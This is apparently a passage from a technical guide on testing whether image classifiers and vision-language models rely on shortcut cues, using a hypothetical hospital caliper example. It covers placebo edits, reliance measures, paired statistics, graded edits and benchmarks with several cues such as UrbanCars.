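Suppose the invented hospital's tester erases the calipers from the 400 diseased images that have them. The classifier got 380 of these images right before the edit and gets 280 right after it, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 70%. Two models could explain the hospital's original counts. The one that relied on calipers would now get 240 right, and the one that judged only the tissue would still get 380. The actual result lies between these, and part of the 25-point fall may come from smudges left where the calipers were. To measure that part, the tester needs images that have similar smudges but an unchanged cue.

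### Placebo edits and matched controls

A placebo edit damages the image in the same way as the removal but leaves the suspected cue alone. To make one, the tester can copy the mask that covers the calipers, shift it so that it misses them, and fill the new area with the same method. If accuracy falls as much as it did after the removal, losing the calipers doesn't explain the fall.

A placebo edit therefore rules out the fill, the lost pixels and the odd look of the image as explanations, provided it damages the image as much as the real edit does. Removing calipers that lie across a lesion can delete part of the lesion, while a placebo in the black corner of the scan deletes nothing of interest. The shifted mask should therefore also cross the lesion, and reach the lesion's edge about as often as the original mask. DeGrave and colleagues' random X-ray patches were placebo edits that matched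 the side markers in size but rarely in brightness.

A matched control is a comparison condition with the same side effects as the edit, but in which the cue doesn't point to a wrong answer. It is especially useful when the tester adds a cue. If calipers drawn on healthy scans make the classifier call more of them diseased, the classifier may be reacting to bright lines in general. The tester can check this by drawing lines of the same length and brightness that are unrelated to the diagnosis, such as part of a depth scale.

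Mohammad and Younis have a matched control for each of the edits with which they test vision-language models:

| Cue | Misleading edit | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Erase an object, leave the things that usually accompany it, and ask whether the object is there | Ask about an unrelated absent object in the same edited photograph |
| Sentence | Paste a sentence that denies a visible object | Paste a sentence that confirms it |
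| Label | Paste the name of an absent object and ask whether that object is there | Paste the name of an object that is there |

The first control corrects for models that say yes to everything. Such a model is wrong every time after the object is removed, which looks like complete reliance on the surroundings. It is also wrong every time about the unrelated object, so subtracting the control leaves a reliance of zero. A placebo edit that fills in a patch of background wouldn't expose this problem, because the object would still be there and "yes" would be right.

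### A comparison edit can be too weak

Some testers compare the real edit with a small, harmless one, such as a slight blur. *Peel, Don't Whack*, by Ali Alavi, found that this comparison is too lenient.

Alavi's procedure looks for shortcuts automatically. It compares the photographs that a classifier gets right most confidently with those that it gets wrong or nearly wrong, and language models propose differences between the two groups, such as water behind the birds. It then tests each proposal by removing the suspected cue from one group and adding it to the other. It measures the change in the classifier's margin, which is its score for the class in question minus its score for the alternative. A cue counts as a shortcut if the edit changes the margin significantly more than two small pixel changes do: a brightness change of up to 10% and a slight blur.

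In the first round, the procedure passed every proposal it could test. Alavi then tried placebo edits that used the same operation as the real ones. These edits replaced a water background with another water background, moved a watermark without removing it, or swapped the object beside a car for another of the same type. Ten of the 30 placebos also passed as shortcuts.

This happened because Alavi had picked the photographs for their extreme margins. Extreme margins are often partly due to accidental details in the picture. Almost any large edit, such as replacing the background, disturbs those details and moves the margin back towards an ordinary value. A slight blur is a much smaller edit.

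Alavi therefore repeated all the tests with a stricter rule, under which an edit also had to beat a placebo of the same operation:

| Edits that passed as shortcuts | Compared with pixel changes only | Compared with a placebo as well |
|---|---|---|
| A second placebo in place of the real edit | 14 of 64 | 0 of 64 |
| Real edits in the first round | 34 of 34 | 34 of 34 |
| Cues that the classifier had since been trained to ignore | 9 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

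The first row checks the test itself. A second placebo doesn't change the cue, so every pass is a false alarm, and the lenient rule produced false alarms more than a fifth of the time. In the last row, the effects were no larger than those of a placebo, though the classifiers may still have relied on the cues a little.

Replacing the lenient rule with the stricter one left the final list of shortcuts unchanged in all 11 runs, because the real shortcuts were so strong. In one run on bird photographs, changing the background lowered the margin by 8.65 on average, compared with 1.87 for the placebo. With a weaker cue, the choice of comparison could have changed the result. Alavi added the placebo after seeing the first results, so the test wasn't planned in advance, but this doesn't affect the false alarms in the first row.

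The hospital's tester can run the same check by making two placebo copies of each scan, with the mask in different places, and treating one of them as the real edit. If the comparison appears to show a shortcut, the procedure isn't ready to test for reliance on the calipers.

A suitable placebo isn't always available. An image without a watermark has no watermark to move, so Alavi relied on tests that removed existing watermarks. Generative editors can also change the cue by accident. When Alavi had one repaint a background to match a description of what was already there, the type of background changed in up to 23% of the images. Such changes inflate the placebo's effect, so subtracting it makes reliance look smaller than it is.

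### Four measures and when they mislead

For n images, let x be an original, x′ its edited copy, y the correct answer and ŷ the model's answer. The simplest measure is the accuracy drop:

$$\text{accuracy drop} = \text{accuracy}(x) - \text{accuracy}(x')$$

The drop in accuracy after an edit includes any damage the edit itself does, and gains on some images can cancel losses on others. The hospital also has 100 healthy images with calipers, of which the classifier gets 60 right. If erasing the calipers raises that to 90, accuracy on all 500 images with calipers falls from 88% to 74%. This is a drop of 14 points overall but 25 points on the 400 diseased images, so the tester should report the two classes separately.

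The flip rate is the share of images on which the answer changes:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i) \neq \hat{y}(x'_i)\right]$$

The bracket counts 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree, so gains and losses can't cancel. But the flip rate doesn't show whether the new answers are better or worse. It also needs a baseline, because many vision-language models choose their words partly at random and may give two different answers to the same image. The tester can show the model each original image twice, measure how often its answers differ, and subtract that rate from the flip rate for the edited images.

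A flip rate can be close to zero even when a model relies heavily on shortcuts. *Peel, Don't Whack* describes networks that learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight added cues, including a corner patch, a tint and a border. Changing one cue rarely changed the answer, because the other seven still indicated the original answer. In three of five training runs, a test based on flips detected no shortcuts, while a test based on the margin detected all eight.

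The third measure is the average change in the model's score s, such as its log odds of disease:

$$\text{score change} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[s(x_i) - s(x'_i)\right]$$

Measuring the change in log odds detects shifts too small to change an answer, but it may exaggerate their practical importance. A fall in probability from 99.9% to 99% changes the log odds by 2.3 without changing the diagnosis, while a fall from 55% to 45% reverses the diagnosis but changes the log odds by only 0.4. Some networks also give more extreme scores than others, so the same score change can mean different things in two models.

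Reliance compares errors under two edits. Mohammad and Younis define it as

$$R = P\left[\hat{y}(x^{\neq}) \neq y^{\neq}\right] - P\left[\hat{y}(x^{=}) \neq y^{=}\right]$$

where x^≠ is the image after the misleading edit, x^= is the image after the control edit, and y^≠ and y^= are the correct answers in each case. If a model is wrong on 40% of the misleading images and 15% of the control images, its reliance is 0.25. In practice, they average the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer, which uses more information than counting errors. When they counted plain yes and no answers instead, the ranking of 30 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The measure therefore also works for models that return only text.

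A measure of reliance can only be as good as its control. If a model is already wrong on 90% of the control images, the misleading edit can raise its error rate by at most 10 percentage points, however strongly the cue influences the model. A model may also score low because it can't perceive the cue. LLaVA-1.5 couldn't read the labels that Mohammad and Younis pasted, but larger lettering might still mislead it.

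### The caliper test with a placebo

The hospital's tester now makes two copies of each of the 400 diseased images, one without calipers and one with a placebo edit. The classifier gets 280 right without calipers and 360 right after the placebo:

| | Right | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 380 of 400 | 95% | |
| Placebo edit | 360 of 400 | 90% | 5 points |
| Calipers removed | 280 of 400 | 70% | 25 points |

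The drop beyond the placebo is 25 − 5 = 20 points. Removal is the misleading edit, because missing calipers suggest that a patient is healthy, and the placebo is the control. The model errs on 30% of the images after removal and 10% after the placebo, so the reliance formula also gives 30 − 10 = 20 points.

Each image appears under both edits, so the tester can also compare the results image by image:

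| | Right without calipers | Wrong without calipers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after placebo | 270 | 90 | 360 |
| Wrong after placebo | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 280 | 120 | 400 |

The model was right on 270 images after both edits and wrong on 30 after both, so these 300 images don't show which edit did more harm. It was right on the other 100 after only one of the edits. If removing the calipers did no more harm than the placebo, that edit would be equally likely to be the removal or the placebo for each image. About 50 of the 100 would then be right only after the placebo, but the actual number is 90.

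McNemar's test measures how surprising this is. With b = 90 images right only after the placebo and c = 10 right only without calipers, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{80^2}{100} = 64$$

If the two edits were equally harmful, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. A statistic of 64 is equivalent to getting 90 heads in 100 coin tosses. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 5, so 90 is eight standard deviations above the expected 50, and the statistic is the square of 8. A difference this large makes chance an implausible explanation.

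The statistic doesn't show how large the effect is, so the tester should also calculate a confidence interval. The estimated difference is (b − c)/n = 80/400 = 0.20, and its standard error is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{100 - 16}}{400} = 0.0229$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.5 points, in each direction, so it runs from about 15.5 to 24.5 points. If the tester had treated the two sets of results as coming from different images, the interval would have been wider, from 14.6 to 25.4. Pairing the results by image narrows the interval because the model tends to classify an image with an obvious tumour correctly under both edits, and this kind of variation cancels in the difference between the two results.

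The calculation assumes that the images are independent. If the hospital took several scans of each patient, the tester should use one per patient, or resample whole patients to get the interval. If the two deciding cells contain only a few images, an exact binomial calculation is safer than the formula. The tester should also keep all 400 images, including the 20 that the classifier initially got wrong. If the test used only the other 380, an edit could lower accuracy but never raise it, which is a milder form of the problem with Alavi's extreme photographs.

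The interval covers only the variation between images. If the removal mask hides more of the lesion than the placebo mask does, some of the 20 points come from that difference, and collecting more images won't remove the error.

### Reliance measured on 100 photographs

Mohammad and Younis used this approach to measure how much vision-language models rely on a scene's usual contents and on text in the image. They took 100 labelled photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, applied the edits and controls described earlier, and calculated reliance for each model and cue. This took a few minutes for most models.

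One test measured how much the editing itself affected the answers of two small models on 99 photographs. The placebo edit filled in patches of background the size of the erased object, away from any labelled object. This moved the log odds of the answer by 0.32 to 0.41, compared with 2.8 to 3.8 for erasing the object. Erasing the object also had little effect on the answers to an unrelated question, whether the scene was indoors. The fill therefore accounts for about a tenth of the effect in these two models, though others may be more sensitive to it.

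A model may still recognise traces of the erased object, such as its shadow, and neither the placebo nor the matched control can rule this out. An object detector still found the object in 20 of the 100 edited photographs. Excluding these 20 photographs lowered average reliance on the surroundings from 0.274 to 0.228 but barely changed the ranking of the models. Traces therefore seem to affect the measured reliance more than the ranking.

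One hundred photographs are enough to distinguish models that differ a lot. For reliance on the surroundings, the standard error of a typical model was 0.033, about half the spread between models, so the ranking of two similar models is unreliable. For reliance on text, where models differ far more, the standard error was about a seventh of the spread.

The main test was whether the measure predicts errors on digitally unedited photographs. One set, SCAM, shows real objects with a handwritten sticker that names something else. Another pairs COCO scenes with 558 questions about objects that the scenes suggest but don't contain. The third, DASH-B, contains web images that other researchers selected because they make models report absent objects. The table gives rank correlations between reliance and errors across models, where 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order on both. The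 "yes" tendency is how readily a model says yes when asked about absent objects unrelated to the scene.

| Errors to predict | Models | Reliance | "Yes" tendency | Reliance, with "yes" tendency held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra false "yes" answers caused by real stickers | 30 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| The same, models not used to design the measure | 9 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| False "yes" answers on unedited COCO scenes | 18 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
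| False "yes" answers on DASH-B | 30 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| The same, models not used to design the measure | 9 | 0.80 | 0.98 | −0.03 |

The sticker result is good evidence that digital edits can substitute for real ones. Mohammad and Younis had measured reliance with pasted labels, and they fixed their predictions before testing the models on any of the sticker photographs. With only nine models, though, the 95% interval around 0.93 runs from 0.58 to 1.00. On DASH-B, a model's tendency to answer yes predicted its errors better than reliance did, so measuring reliance added little there.

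Reliance predicts errors only for the same kind of cue. When the researchers measured reliance with sentences that deny a visible object, its correlation with sticker errors was −0.50. A model that ignores "there is no dog here" may still answer "dog" because of a label that reads "dog". Measured reliance also depends on the wording and design of the text. For six models, a new style of text changed the answer 1.6 to 2.3 times as often as predicted from a single earlier style, so the researchers averaged over four styles.

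Measured reliance also depends on the format of the question. Reliance measured with yes-or-no questions did not predict how models ranked when they had to name the object in a sticker photograph in their own words (its correlation with reliance in the new format was −0.02). When the researchers measured reliance again in the new format, it predicted the damage from real stickers with a correlation of 0.79 across ten further models.

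Mohammad and Younis also use reliance to choose a model for a particular job, with a score that they test on CueDial, a benchmark of their own, among other collections:

$$\text{predicted error} = \text{ordinary error} + R \times d$$

Here d is the share of questions in which the cue misleads. Suppose model A has an ordinary error of 6% and a reliance of 0.27, and model B has 9% and 0.06. At d = 5%, the predicted error is 7.4% for A and 9.3% for B. At d = 80%, it is 27.6% for A and 13.8% for B, so B is the better choice.

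On new images from two collections where 80% of the questions were misleading, models selected using this score were wrong 18.8% of the time, compared with 30.4% for models selected by ordinary error alone. On new COCO images, the two methods did about equally well, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

On COCO, the score predicted an average error of 35.2%, but the models were wrong only 7.7% of the time because most of the supposedly misleading questions were easy for all of them. Reliance measured on edited images is therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a model will fail.

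### Fading a cue in steps

A graded edit changes the cue a little at a time, and plotting the model's output against the strength of the cue gives a response curve. An overlay is easy to fade if the tester has a clean copy of the image:

$$I_a = a\,I_{\text{original}} + (1-a)\,I_{\text{clean}}$$

At a = 1 the calipers are fully visible, at a = 0.5 they are half transparent, and at a = 0 they are gone.

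In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2026) propose testing image classifiers with graded edits. They compare the method to giving a drug in several doses. A very high dose may cancel the drug's benefit, so a trial comparing only the highest dose with no drug could wrongly conclude that the drug does nothing. Similarly, a classifier that estimates age might judge a young person to be older as brown hair turns grey, then younger again as it turns platinum blond. Comparing only the first and last pictures would miss these changes.

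To summarise a curve, Penzel and Denzler estimate its slope at each of m steps and average the sizes:

$$\text{mean slope} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|\frac{\Delta F}{\Delta x}\right|_j$$

Here F is the model's output and x is the strength of the cue. A mean slope of 0.01 means the output changes by one percentage point per step on average. With only two settings, cue present and cue absent, the mean slope is the size of the difference between the two outputs, which is similar to the causal concept effect of Goyal and colleagues.

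Random fluctuations also produce slopes, so Penzel and Denzler shuffle the order of the outputs 10,000 times and test whether the real sequence has an unusual mean slope compared with the shuffled ones. A significant result means that the output changes systematically with the cue, but the change may be tiny. In an experiment with cats and dogs, changing the brightness of the background had a significant effect on the output of every network, although the predicted class did not change on average for any of them.

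That experiment also shows why the curve is worth looking at. The researchers trained one network on ordinary photographs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. They then used a generative editor to darken a dog's fur in small steps. Both biased networks changed their answers as the fur darkened, while the ordinary network kept answering "dog". Yet the mean slopes were similar, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the ordinary one, because the mean slope doesn't measure whether the answer changes.

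The average change per step also can't distinguish a gradual change from a sudden one. If a classifier's output falls from 0.9 to 0.3 in six equal steps, the average change is 0.1 per step. If it stays at 0.9 for five steps and then drops to 0.3, the average is the same. The difference is important for the calipers because a classifier that still responds fully to them at 10% opacity could also respond to the faint outline left by a careless removal. The tester would then have to clean the images more thoroughly.

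Penzel and Denzler also faded coloured patches from the skin archive, which normally appear only beside benign lesions, into ten photographs of melanomas. Four networks trained on data with patches beside half of the benign moles had mean slopes of 0.0021 to 0.0053, while the same four designs trained without patches had slopes of 0.0006 or less. The low slopes serve as a control, showing that blending in a patch has little effect on a network that hasn't learned to use it. In one of the biased networks, the average answer changed from melanoma to healthy as the patch became more visible.

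With a generative editor, the steps are less reliable than with a simple blend. The supplement to Penzel and Denzler's paper shows that the same setting can turn one animal's fur black and barely affect another's. An average over many photographs can therefore look gradual even if the answer changes abruptly in each one. When told to darken only the background, the editor sometimes darkened or replaced the animal instead, so the researchers used ordinary image processing for that test.

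For the calipers, the tester should also fade the placebo area into its fill in the same steps and plot both curves. If the curves drop together at first and separate only once the calipers are nearly invisible, the early drop comes from the fill.

### Edits that change the correct answer

If erasing the calipers also erases the only sign of disease, the tester counts a reasonable answer of "healthy" as an error, which makes the model's reliance on the calipers look too high. The placebo edit compensates for this only if it erases lesions as often as the caliper edit does.

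To find out how common such bad edits are, clinicians can inspect a random sample without seeing the classifier's answers. Even if they find none, the rest may contain some. The Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper limit, which is the highest rate of bad edits that would still leave a 5% chance of finding so few. If m edits are all good, the limit δ satisfies (1 − δ)^m = 0.05, so

$$\delta = 1 - 0.05^{1/m}$$

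If an audit finds no bad edits, the limit is 5.8% for 50 edits and 1.0% for 300. Alavi audited 50 edits of each type and rejected any type with a limit above 15%, which allows at most three bad edits. The automatic audit correctly rejected a deliberately bad type of edit, which pasted in a bird of the wrong class. It passed the background and watermark edits, finding no errors in either.

If the clinicians accept all 50 of the caliper removals they inspect, up to 5.8% of the 400 edits, or about 23, could still be bad. In the worst case, all 23 would be among the 90 images that the classifier got right only after the placebo. Without them, the difference would be (67 − 10)/377, or about 15 points instead of 20, so the calipers would still have a substantial effect.

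Bad edits can also hide reliance, which matters when the tester wants to show that a model is robust. If the answer flips on a share g of the accepted edits, the flip rate on the good ones could be as high as

$$\frac{g}{1-\delta}$$

because all the flips may have happened on good edits. With g = 10% and δ = 5.8%, that is 10.6%. Alavi combines this correction with allowances for sampling error to get a guaranteed upper limit on a model's error rate on validly edited images. For photographs of birds, the limit was 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured error was only 1.6% to 1.8%. The guarantee requires a fresh sample, which the tester hasn't used to choose the edits, and it fails if some kinds of image are more likely than others to pass inspection.

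Automatic checks can miss most of the unintended changes to an object. *Peel, Don't Whack* reports a trial of InstructPix2Pix, an editor that follows written instructions, on two sets of bird photographs and one of cars. The editor redrew the bird or car in 75% to 81% of the edits. A vision-language model was meant to reject these, but 38% to 81% of the edits it accepted still had an altered object. Restricting the edit to the area outside the object reduced this share to zero.

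Many edits also failed to change the cue. In one of the bird sets, the checking model accepted 92.5% of the edits, but only 53% of those had the intended background. Such failures make reliance look too low, so the inspection has to confirm both that the core content is intact and that the cue has changed. The inspection also needs a control, because one automatic judge misidentified the object in 2% to 14% of unedited photographs. When using that judge, Alavi therefore counted an edit as bad only if the judge's answer changed between the original and the edited copy.

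Inspecting only the images on which the model went wrong finds bad items quickly but greatly overstates how common they are. Mohammad and Younis had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, check 837 questions on which at least 27 of 30 models disagreed with the recorded answer, and it judged the recorded answer wrong in 722. Among 218 randomly chosen questions that it could decide, it judged the recorded answer wrong in only 6.

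Selective inspection also biases the measurement. If the tester discards bad caliper removals only where the classifier failed, the number of errors can only fall, while equally bad edits with answers scored as correct stay in. The tester should either inspect all the images or use the random sample to set a limit, and should discard a scan from both the removal and placebo results so that the pairs stay intact.

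## Testing several cues together

In Alavi's networks with eight added cues, changing one cue rarely changed the answer. The same can happen with only two cues, and a tester who edits them one at a time could then conclude that the model uses neither.

Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by adding up three weights, in log-odds: 2.20 for the animal itself, 2.94 for a patch in the corner and 1.39 for a tint. The patch and the tint each have a "cat" version and a "dog" version. The tester reverses a cue by swapping one version for the other, so its weight counts against the right answer. The classifier is right if the total is above zero.

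| Edit | Total | Probability of the right answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.20 + 2.94 + 1.39 = 6.53 | 99.9% | |
| Patch reversed | 2.20 − 2.94 + 1.39 = 0.65 | 66% | 5.88 |
| Tint reversed | 2.20 + 2.94 − 1.39 = 3.75 | 98% | 2.78 |
| Both reversed | 2.20 − 2.94 − 1.39 = −2.13 | 11% | 8.66 |

Neither edit alone changes the answer, so a test based on the flip rate detects neither cue, even though the patch has more weight than the animal. Measuring the change in score detects both. Each edit lowers the score by twice the cue's weight, because it moves that weight from the right answer to the wrong one.

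Removing the patch and the tint would leave 2.20 for the animal, so the classifier would still be right. To produce an error, the tester has to make the cues contradict the animal, just as missing calipers contradict signs of disease in the tissue.

The flip rate works better on images whose cues already conflict. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi calculates weights like these as ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of training images in which a cue matches the label. The three weights above correspond to 90%, 95% and 80%. In a collection with these shares, the tint doesn't match the label in one image in five, and reversing the patch changes the answer in most of those images. If the cues vary independently within each class, reversing the patch changes 26% of all answers and reversing the tint changes 14%.

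Such images matter less when there are more cues or the cues are more reliable. In the eight-cue networks, randomizing any one cue changed at most 1.3% of the answers.

### What the additive rule predicts after retraining

Reversing a cue at test time changes the image and leaves the classifier alone. Alavi's theorem is about a developer who also changes the classifier, by retraining it on edited images. To train away a cue, the developer gives every training image a random version of it, so that it no longer predicts the label. The retrained classifier is right on an image if

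$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{supporting}} s_j - \sum_{\text{reversed}} s_j > 0$$

where s is the weight of a cue and the sums include only the cues that the developer hasn't trained away. The proof assumes a linear classifier, cues that vary independently within each class, and edits to every training image.

In the example, training away the tint makes the classifier worse on some images. With the patch reversed, the total was 0.65, but without the tint's support it is 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, and the classifier is now wrong. The worst case still improves, from −2.13 to −0.74. In general, the rule implies that training away another cue never makes the worst combination worse, but can turn right answers into wrong ones in other combinations.

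Training away the patch works much better. The worst remaining total is 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, so the classifier gets every combination right, although it still uses the tint. A developer doesn't have to train away every shortcut if the core cue outweighs all the remaining ones together.

Faulty edits reduce this benefit. If an edit turns the cat into a dog but keeps the label "cat", training on it weakens the core cue. The rule tolerates a share of faulty edits of up to

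$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}$$

where p is the share of images in which the core cue matches the label, R is the total weight of the remaining shortcuts, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. After the patch is gone, R is 1.39 and σ(R) is 0.8, so the limit is (0.9 − 0.8)/0.8 = 12.5%. If the tint is gone too, it is 50%.

### Four planted cues in deep networks

Deep networks aren't linear, so Alavi tested the rule on 8,000 small photographs of cats and dogs with four planted cues: a black or white corner patch, a slight red or blue tint, a green or magenta border, and a grating of faint horizontal or vertical stripes. Each cue matched the label in 95% of the training images. Alavi trained five networks for each of the 16 possible choices of which cues to train away, and tested every network on 2,000 new photographs in all 16 combinations of supporting and reversed cues.

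The ordinary networks, which had not been trained to ignore any cue, were 99.2% accurate on test images with the usual mix of cues. Reversing one cue mostly left accuracy at 93% or above, but accuracy fell to 0.0% with the worst combination of cues.

The effects of single edits predicted the effects of combined ones very well. For each photograph, Alavi started from the score with all cues supporting the right answer and subtracted the change that each single reversal had caused. The predicted accuracies with two or more cues reversed were off by 1.0 percentage point on average and 16 points at most (R² = 0.996). Some of these accuracies were easy to predict, because a network with three cues trained away has only one left to respond to.

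It was important to do this for each photograph separately. Predictions that used each cue's average effect across photographs, instead of its effect on the photograph being tested, were off by 2.9 points on average and 69.8 points at worst.

That comparison concerns edits at test time, but the effects of retraining also mostly followed the rule. Training away one more cue changed accuracy significantly in 72.5% of the comparisons, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. When the trained-away cue had supported the right answer and a remaining cue was reversed, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average.

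| Cues trained away | Accuracy in the worst combination |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| One | 0.1% |
| Two | 0.7% |
| Three | 6.3% |
| All four | 70.9% |

Each planted cue was stronger than the animal, so the rule predicts that a single remaining cue is enough to ruin worst-case performance. The first three rows therefore look like failure even if the removals were working. A developer who judged progress by worst-case performance alone might have given up after removing two shortcuts.

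The networks' results differed from the theory in two ways. Where all the reversed cues were already gone, training away another cue lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on average, although the simple rule predicts no harm. Most of the drop came when the last cue was removed. The network had been relying on the planted cues to get the right answer on photographs in which it couldn't recognise the animal, and even with all four cues gone its accuracy was only about 73%.

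The theory also predicts that accuracy holds up until the share of faulty edits reaches a threshold and then collapses. In the networks, accuracy declined gradually. With all four cues trained away, accuracy on the worst combination fell from 73.3% to 54.7% as the share of faulty edits rose from zero to 30%. The theory therefore predicts the direction of a change better than it predicts how many faulty edits are acceptable.

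Alavi found the same pattern in more realistic pictures of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, some with a watermark. Both the background and the watermark usually matched the class.

| Cue trained away | Neither reversed | Background reversed | Watermark reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | 99.3% | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Watermark | 99.2% | 86.2% | 99.5% | 85.8% |
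| Both | 98.3% | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.3% |

In the first row, the single edits lower accuracy by 7.7 and 2.3 points, and the combined edit lowers it by 33.1. Adding the single losses would therefore badly underestimate the risk, even if the effects on the score are additive. Average scores would also mislead. The bird outweighs both cues together on average, so applying the rule to the averages would predict no errors in any column. The errors come from photographs in which the bird is harder to recognise or the cues have more effect than usual.

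### UrbanCars

The best-known benchmark with two deliberate shortcuts is UrbanCars, which Li and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the ImageNet watermark test. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object to its right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" ones, such as trucks and vans. The two shortcuts are the background, such as an alley or a forest road, and the other object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The training set has 4,000 pictures of each class.

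The background matches the car in 95% of training pictures, and the object also matches the car in 95%, independently of the background. Both match in 90.25% of pictures, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or 20 pictures out of 8,000. The test set contains all eight combinations of car, background and object equally often.

An ordinary ResNet-50 was 97.6% accurate when the test pictures were weighted like the training set. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was unusual for the car, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were. Someone who tested each cue separately and added the losses would have expected a drop of about 27 points.

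These figures compare groups of pictures, but Alavi rebuilt the collection in layers, so one part of a picture can be swapped exactly. Swapping only the background changed 22.9% of an ordinary network's answers, and swapping only the object changed 18.0%.

Li and colleagues then tried to train models not to rely on the shortcuts. One method, SUBG, discards training pictures until the labelled cue no longer predicts the class. Another, their own Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer on each type of edited picture and combines the layers' predictions. The last three columns of the table give the difference from ordinary accuracy, in percentage points.

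| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| SUBG, background labels | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| SUBG, object labels | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| SUBG, both labels | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Dealing with one shortcut made the other much more harmful. A developer who trained with object labels and then tested only the object cue would have concluded that the training fully worked.

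Some of the damage may come from discarding data. SUBG can keep only about 800 of the 8,000 pictures when it balances the object, and only about 80 when it balances both cues, which probably explains the 71.1%. But a method that reweights pictures instead of discarding them also widened the background gap, to 31.4 points, when it used only object labels.

When a developer trains away one of two shortcuts, the model may use the other exactly as before but make more errors because it has lost the support of the first, as the additive rule describes. Or the model may start to use the other shortcut more. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these two cases.

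A network can also start relying on a cue it did not use before, once it is retrained without the others. In one of Alavi's cat-and-dog networks, changing the grating initially moved the score by 0.08, less than some harmless edits did. After the network was retrained without the other three cues, changing the grating moved the score by 2.97. Retraining can therefore make a list of shortcuts out of date, so the tester should test every cue again, including those that had no effect the first time.

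Unknown cues are a problem for the same reason. In the eight-cue experiment, Alavi trained away four cues and reversed various combinations of the other four. Average accuracy on those combinations fell from 89.7% to 47.3%, so robustness to the four known cues didn't carry over to the rest.

Correcting a shortcut by other means can also have this side effect. *Inference Dynamics* reports that on UrbanCars, correcting one shortcut raised the remaining effect of the other by more than 0.05 in 11.8% of cases, though the increase was usually small.

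### An additive fit in vision-language models

In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (November 2026) fitted an additive model to vision-language models to study what determines whether they answer from a picture or from their expectations. The pictures contradicted those expectations, for example by showing a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot.

They blurred each picture or added noise in steps, and measured the strength of the expectation by asking the same question without a picture. They then fitted

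$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a \ln\tau - b\pi + c$$

where P is the probability that the model answers from the picture, τ measures the picture's clarity and π the strength of the expectation. For a blur of width s pixels, τ is 1/(1 + s²).

For LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, the coefficient a was 0.31. A blur of 3 pixels gives τ = 0.1 and lowers the log-odds by 0.31 × 2.30 = 0.71. This reduces a probability of 73% to 57%, or one of 50% to 33%. The two effects add, meaning that the blur lowers the log-odds by the same amount however strong the expectation is.

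Both a and b were clearly above zero in 10 of the 11 open models. To check whether the effects add, Vankadaru and DuTell included a term that lets the effect of blur depend on the expectation. In 11 of 13 fits, this term stayed within a limit they had set in advance.

This is only indirect support for adding up the effects of a patch and a tint, because one of the two cues isn't in the picture. On held-out pictures, the model also explained only 3% to 10% of the deviance, a measure of how far predicted probabilities are from actual outcomes. The unexplained part could easily include an interaction that matters for particular kinds of picture.

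The study also combined edits by heavily blurring pictures and then restoring only the surprising object. This raised the share of answers based on the picture by 10 to 35 percentage points in all nine models tested, while restoring an equal area elsewhere changed it little. The method is useful for shortcut tests because it shows whether one part of an image is enough to bring the answer back, which removing that part from an intact image can't show.

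Resizing can remove a subtle edit before the picture reaches the model. Three of the models shrink every picture to a fixed size, which undid most of the blur when the researchers applied it to the full-size picture. The estimated effect of clarity was close to zero with that method, but rose to between 0.31 and 0.33 when they blurred the picture after resizing. A tester should check that a faint grating or a thin caliper line is still there at the size the model receives.

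### Choosing the combinations

With two to four suspected cues, the tester can make every combination. If each cue has two versions, k cues need 2^k versions of each image, including the original. Four cues and 500 images give 8,000 images, which is few enough to run through most classifiers.

Each combination also needs a placebo with the same number of edits, because the side effects of several edits may add up. That brings the total for four cues to 31 versions per image. The order matters if the edits overlap. Alavi added the tint before the patch, so that the tint didn't alter the patch's colour.

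With two cues, A and B, four scores for an image show whether the effects add:

$$\text{interaction} = s_{\text{original}} - s_A - s_B + s_{AB}$$

Here s_A is the score with A reversed, and s_AB is the score with both reversed. For the cat-and-dog example, this is 6.53 − 0.65 − 3.75 − 2.13 = 0, so the effects add exactly.

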